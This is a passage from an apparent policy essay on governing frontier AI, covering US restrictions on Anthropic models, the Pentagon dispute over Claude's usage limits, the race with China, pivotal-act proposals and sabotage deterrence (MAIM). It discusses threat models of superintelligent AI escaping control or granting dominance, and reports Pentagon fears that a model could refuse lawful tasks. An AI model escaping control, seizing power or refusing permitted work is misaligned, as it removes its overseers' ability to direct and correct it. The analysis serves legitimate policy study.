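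The company also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models, share information about jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. It would have been useful on 12 June, because the main dispute was over how much the jailbreak added to what existing tools could do.

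Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Other developers also have no agreed standard. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers at first, after a government request.

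This amounts to a licensing system, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. A licence can be a good safeguard, but developers need to know the requirements for getting one, and outsiders must be able to check that officials treat every company alike.

### The race with China

Governments also cite urgency as a reason to go faster. They argue that AI will decide which country is strongest, that China is close behind, and that safeguards take time the United States cannot spare. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and traces it through official speeches and company documents. In 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI told the government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United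 States by 2030.

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had urged slower development, President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would benefit only China, according to the Cyprus Mail. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed industry-wide coordination. He argued that each company already has a strong incentive to prevent harm because it would be liable. That incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

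The argument deserves a serious answer, because if the first country to build a much more capable system could dominate the others, losing the race might be irreversible. The Allied scientists who feared a German bomb reasoned the same way, and had good grounds to begin work on their own. Verification is also difficult. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, points out that inspectors can look for missile silos, but a developer can train a model covertly in a private data centre. A government that slowed down could not be sure that its rival had done the same.

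Abiri replies that AI leads do not last. By one measure, the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage. He also denies that regulation necessarily slows innovation. Weaker oversight, he argues, makes a country less secure by increasing the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

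The point about short leads can support either side, since a government with a narrow lead may feel it has even less time to spare. The claim about innovation is less convincing. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, and a mandatory two-month test delays a release however well officials design it. His security argument is the best of the three. A stolen or badly controlled American model could harm Americans even if the United States were ahead, so speed alone doesn't make the country safer.

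Safeguards can use up more of a country's lead in AI if they delay research as well as release. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and every new model must pass a two-month test before release. If developers can use the model in their own research during the test, each release comes two months late, and the lead in released models falls to four months and stays there. If they must also wait two months before using each model to build the next, the delays can add up, and three generations could use up the whole six months. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers would carry on with older models and Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait applies to research, so its supporters need to answer the objection that delays add up, which release tests largely avoid.

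The administration has accepted some delays. Its June order kept a leading American model from the public for 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead, and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned that this could hurt the United States in the race. Officials could answer that briefly banning one product is different from slowing the whole industry. Even so, they evidently think some risks justify losing time. They should say which risks those are, instead of rejecting safeguards in general because of China.

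An AI race has no obvious end, so a government could cite one to excuse weak safeguards indefinitely. A government that does so should publish its estimates of the lead and of the delay each safeguard would cause, and let someone outside the programme check both every few months.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Urgency also played a part in an earlier dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use", but Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

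On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he found that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

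The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because a military cannot safely depend on software that may refuse a lawful order, and the public did not elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. The appeals court in Washington accepted this by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why".

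Anthropic answers that it stated its limits openly and that enforcing a contract in good faith is not sabotage. A federal court in California agreed in August, in a case about a separate designation made under a different law, which requires an adversary. The court also found that the government unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling.

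Anthropic has the better case on urgency, even though the Washington court upheld the government's findings. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. An orderly removal takes time, but the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days for it and will struggle to show that it had no time to hear the company's objections first.

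The dispute has also made people suspicious of the Fable 5 order. Sacks denied any connection, while Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The California finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's conduct, so it does not show why Commerce acted three months later. It is still a good reason for someone outside the administration to examine the evidence whenever officials cite an emergency to act against a company they are already fighting.

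Anthropic's two limits were a weak check on the government because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If Americans want to rule out mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Congress will have to ban them.

### Powers that need no emergency

Some governments can restrict AI models without declaring an emergency. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its sale, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. The Commission can therefore try milder measures before it removes a model. It should also get early warning of problems, because developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

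China relies more on checks before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of public-facing models that could influence public opinion must register them and pass a security assessment. In February 2025, China's national emergency plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Later guidance divides incidents into four severity levels and applies the country's usual sequence of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

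That gives officials a plan before anything goes wrong, which Washington lacked in June. But the Chinese rules mostly concern content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues think preparation for catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want the government to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and to commit in advance to a response if a model has them.

The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six leading technology companies had agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It might improve a company's habits, but a company could ignore audit findings it disliked.

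All these measures are aimed mainly at companies, although a government can also deploy a dangerous system itself.

| Measure | What it can stop | Could it stop the government's own deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Foreigners' access to a named model | No. Federal agencies were among the first to regain Mythos 5. |
| European Commission's powers | The supply of a model in the EU | Only in part. Civilian ministries could lose a withdrawn model, but the Act exempts systems used solely for defence or national security. |
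| China's registration and assessment | Public services that fail the assessment | Probably not, because a military or internal system is not a public service. |
| White House accord | Nothing, unless a company chooses to comply | No. It contains promises by companies about their own conduct. |

In the United States, that leaves the courts and Congress. The California court ruled for Anthropic 177 days after Hegseth's declaration, almost as long as the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude. Judges may therefore act too late to prevent a hasty deployment. Congress could act sooner by refusing money for any high-risk government system that has not passed an independent test. An opposition-led oversight committee like the one Ackerman proposes could examine the secret evidence. A president who claimed there was no time to consult the public would then have to convince some political opponents.

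## Judge plans to stop rivals by force or by a single decisive act

Congress can restrain its own government by refusing it money, but it cannot restrain a laboratory in another country that way. Someone who believes that a rival's AI could kill everyone may therefore want to stop the rival directly. Writers on AI have suggested that a careful developer could disable everyone else's projects in a single act, or that states could threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance.

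### The case for a pivotal act

A pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that stops everyone else from causing a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument for one in 2022. He believes that an AI far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the first serious failure. He also expects five more developers to be able to build such a system within about two years of the first. Even if the leaders all held back, he argues, weaker developers would eventually build one as chips and methods improved.

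On these premises, a careful developer can't protect the world just by making its own model safe, because the next builder may be careless. It also has to stop others from building. Yudkowsky's example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He said he did not recommend this and meant it as a slight overestimate of the power required. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes his conclusion that "There are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that any AI able to stop every other project would itself be dangerous to run.

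The argument for a pivotal act has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, since one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. A pivotal act would leave only one developer. But the curse would also affect which developer that was, because the one most willing to use such a powerful system would probably be the one most optimistic about controlling it.

### Which premises matter most

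Experts disagree about the danger of power-seeking AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of such AI emerging by 2043. But people who accept the danger can still reject a plan to stop rivals by force or by a single decisive act. The paper treats the loss of human control as a very serious risk, and it concludes that the United States should work on safety and avoid provoking a race.

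The argument depends more on the premise that nobody else will stop the careless builder. That is a forecast of what many governments and companies will do over several years, and it looks weaker than it did in 2022. In June 2026 the US government got two leading models switched off within hours by sending a letter. It couldn't do the same to a laboratory in China, so the premise is stronger when the builder is outside the government's jurisdiction.

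The actor must also be able to trust its own system. Yudkowsky thinks developers are not on course to control an AI this powerful, so in his view nobody is now fit to perform the act. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium instead.

### Critch's objections and his alternative

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that unsafe AI could cause human extinction. In *Pivotal act intentions*, also from 2022, he objects that people judge the act by itself and overlook the harm done by planning it. A developer that intended to destroy other companies' hardware would frighten them, and they would hurry to build powerful AI first. The developer would need staff willing to break property laws and violate borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI to pursue their own idea of the greater good. Once the team had a powerful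 enough system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere.

Success would also concentrate power. A developer able to disable every rival's computers could do the same to a newspaper or a parliament.

A commenter replied that these harms don't settle whether aiming for the act would do more good than harm. That is logically correct, but every developer that adopts the plan adds to the fear and the racing, while at most one of them can carry it out and produce its benefits.

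Critch also thinks a developer with alarming new capabilities doesn't have to act alone. It can demonstrate the capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He calls the alternative to acting alone a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could physically shut down computers running rogue AI. One country might design the devices and others install them, so people could find faults in one part before adding the next.

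Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and what violence they would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Another commenter pointed out that a device in the United States might have to fire into China or Russia, possibly on a false alarm.

These are good objections to the example, but they are weaker against the general proposal, because several institutions have more chances than one to notice a mistake, though they also have more chances to block each other. Critch does not promise that the process would succeed. He would still like humanity to have an emergency means of shutting down dangerous hardware, as long as AI developers are not the ones planning to build it.

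### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to stop one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that races to build it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other country. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states will disable the project before it is finished, and expecting this should deter any state from trying.

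They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack because the victim would retaliate. But a nuclear power retaliates after it has been attacked, whereas a state applying MAIM has to act before the event it fears, on a prediction that may be wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. They suggest several ways to keep it stable:

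- Governments would make clear which responses could follow which steps, starting with spying and ending, in the extreme case, with military strikes.
- They would put large data centres far from cities.
- Inspectors would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.
- States would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

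The standoff is meant to give states time and a reason to agree on verification, not to last for decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because no state could check whether the others were complying. But MAIM requires much the same information, since a government must know what its rival is training before it can decide whether to attack. If inspectors can supply that information, they can also verify a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives a rival a reason to let inspectors in.

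### Unclear triggers, poor visibility and escalation

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has no equivalent. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), deterrence by sabotage assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. If a state acts too early, it attacks an ordinary commercial project, and if it acts too late, it achieves nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes and that current measures of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore study the same project and honestly disagree about how dangerous it was.

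MAIM is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most fearful government decides whether an attack happens. Suppose each of two powers has a 5% chance a year of wrongly concluding that the other is bidding for dominance. Over five years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With four powers, it is about 64%.

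Other critics doubt that the threat is real. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the idea as an example of hype about military AI. Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over apparently harmless research in a nuclear-armed country. Such reluctance would make war less likely but also weaken the deterrent. They think a government might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would therefore be most believable when there was least time to correct a mistake.

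Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not critics approve, so it is more useful to ask how to make the situation stable. The original paper's measures partly address each objection. An agreed ladder of responses reduces misunderstanding, inspections improve visibility, and covert interference is less likely than a missile to start a war. Future AI tools might inspect a site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

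This doesn't solve the trigger problem, because a government can know exactly how its rival will respond to a forbidden project without knowing which projects are forbidden. States also don't always act on such fears. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, both rivals built large arsenals, and no nuclear war has followed. That outcome may have been luck, but the restraint shows that a superpower can decide to live with a danger it once thought intolerable.

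Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested ways to make waiting safer. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed. A country that can survive an attack or a rival's temporary lead has less reason to strike first, but its rival may be tempted to strike before the protection is complete. Governments could reduce that temptation by starting with measures that don't shield a secret project, such as securing hospitals and power grids.

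### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Supporters of the race assume that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

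A rival that understood the danger would have good reason to attack before the leading country finished its project. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win. If the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

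An AI strong enough to defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped control. It would probably have to improve very fast to get that far ahead of rivals, and such fast improvement would make it harder to control. Even if its builders kept control, the few people in charge would gain the same advantage over their own country and could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint scores 10*p* on average and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so it could be the better choice even if verification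 is far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on valuing winning alone at 2. A government that valued it at 9 would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and one that valued it above 10 would race whatever it expected its rival to do. So the argument works only on leaders who believe that winning would be dangerous for them too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

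Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI, but companies already use the models they sell to speed up their own research. Inspectors would have to look inside commercial data centres, where states and companies have the most secrets to protect. Even so, Katzke and Futerman address the risk of war better than MAIM does. They would first try to remove the reason for attacking, while MAIM relies on the fear of attack to hold states back.

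### The *Caroline* formula

An attack on another state has to satisfy the law of self-defence, and the necessity defence does not excuse it. The classic test comes from a raid in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the standard and claimed to have met it.

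Lawyers still apply this formula to anticipatory self-defence, the use of force against an attack that is about to begin. Some think the UN Charter rules out even that, because it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Preventive war goes further, using force against a danger that may appear only later.

| What the formula requires | Pivotal act | Attack under MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is about to begin | No. The rivals are building AI, and most of them intend no harm. | Probably not. The project may be months or years from completion. |
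| There is no other means | Unlikely. The developer could take its evidence to governments. | Unlikely, while negotiation and inspection are possible. |
| There is no time to deliberate | No. Building the AI needed for the act takes years. | Rarely. Large training runs take months. |
| The response is not excessive | No. It would stop careful developers along with careless ones. | Possibly, if it interrupts one project and hurts nobody. |

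A company has an even weaker case than a state, because this right of self-defence belongs to states. A company that destroyed its competitors' hardware would be committing a crime, and a government that ordered it to do so would be responsible for the attack.

Quiet sabotage may fall short of armed force, but it still needs a legal basis. A state can take countermeasures against another state that has broken an obligation to it, but no general rule forbids training a powerful model. A treaty could create an obligation not to do so among its members, but it would not bind a country that stayed out. Yudkowsky had such countries in mind when he wrote that members of a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". To be lawful, such a strike would have to qualify as self-defence or have the UN Security Council's approval.

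In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, arguing that it had to act before the reactor started running. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq went on to seek a bomb in secret, as inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

Supporters of preventive force can object that Webster was thinking about raids and steamers. If superintelligence gave its owner total dominance, the last chance to act might come well before any attack was imminent. The US government made a similar argument about modern weapons in 2002. The following year it invaded Iraq, partly because of weapons programmes that inspectors later found had ended years before. The concern about missing the last chance is legitimate, but allowing force for that reason lets a state go to war based on its own forecast.

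### How sure the actor has to be

A government that injects aerosols needs to predict their effects, but attacking a rival's AI project requires more predictions. The attacking government must know what its attack will do and how the rival will respond. It must also know that, without the attack, the rival would finish the project, the result would be catastrophic, and nobody else would step in. These predictions can be wrong because people can change their minds. The Allies, for example, kept building an atomic bomb to counter a German project that had already been scaled back.

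Small errors in such forecasts can reverse the decision. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. If the true chance that China would build it were 8%, the same government should hold back.

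The same applies to force. Let *q* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes, *r* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *s* the chance that the attack would cause something as bad, such as nuclear war. The risk after an attack is *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*(1 − *r*). Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a comparable disaster, while an agreement has a 30% chance of preventing the catastrophe but only a 1% chance of causing a comparable disaster.

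| Choice | Total risk if *q* is 30% | Total risk if *q* is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30% | 15% |
| Attack | 23.5% | 16.8% |
| Seek an agreement | 21.8% | 11.4% |

An actor that thinks the danger is twice as great as it is would make matters worse by attacking, but would still do some good by seeking an agreement. The agreement does better in both columns even though it is less likely to work. These numbers are invented, and force would look better if an agreement had almost no chance or if an attack carried little risk of war. Anyone who proposes force should have to defend both claims, as well as the claim that the rival is dangerous.

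Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that limit. The physicists could base their estimate on known nuclear reactions, but a government has no comparable basis for predicting what its rival will decide two years from now. Before it considers force, it should therefore offer inspections on equal terms and see whether the rival accepts.
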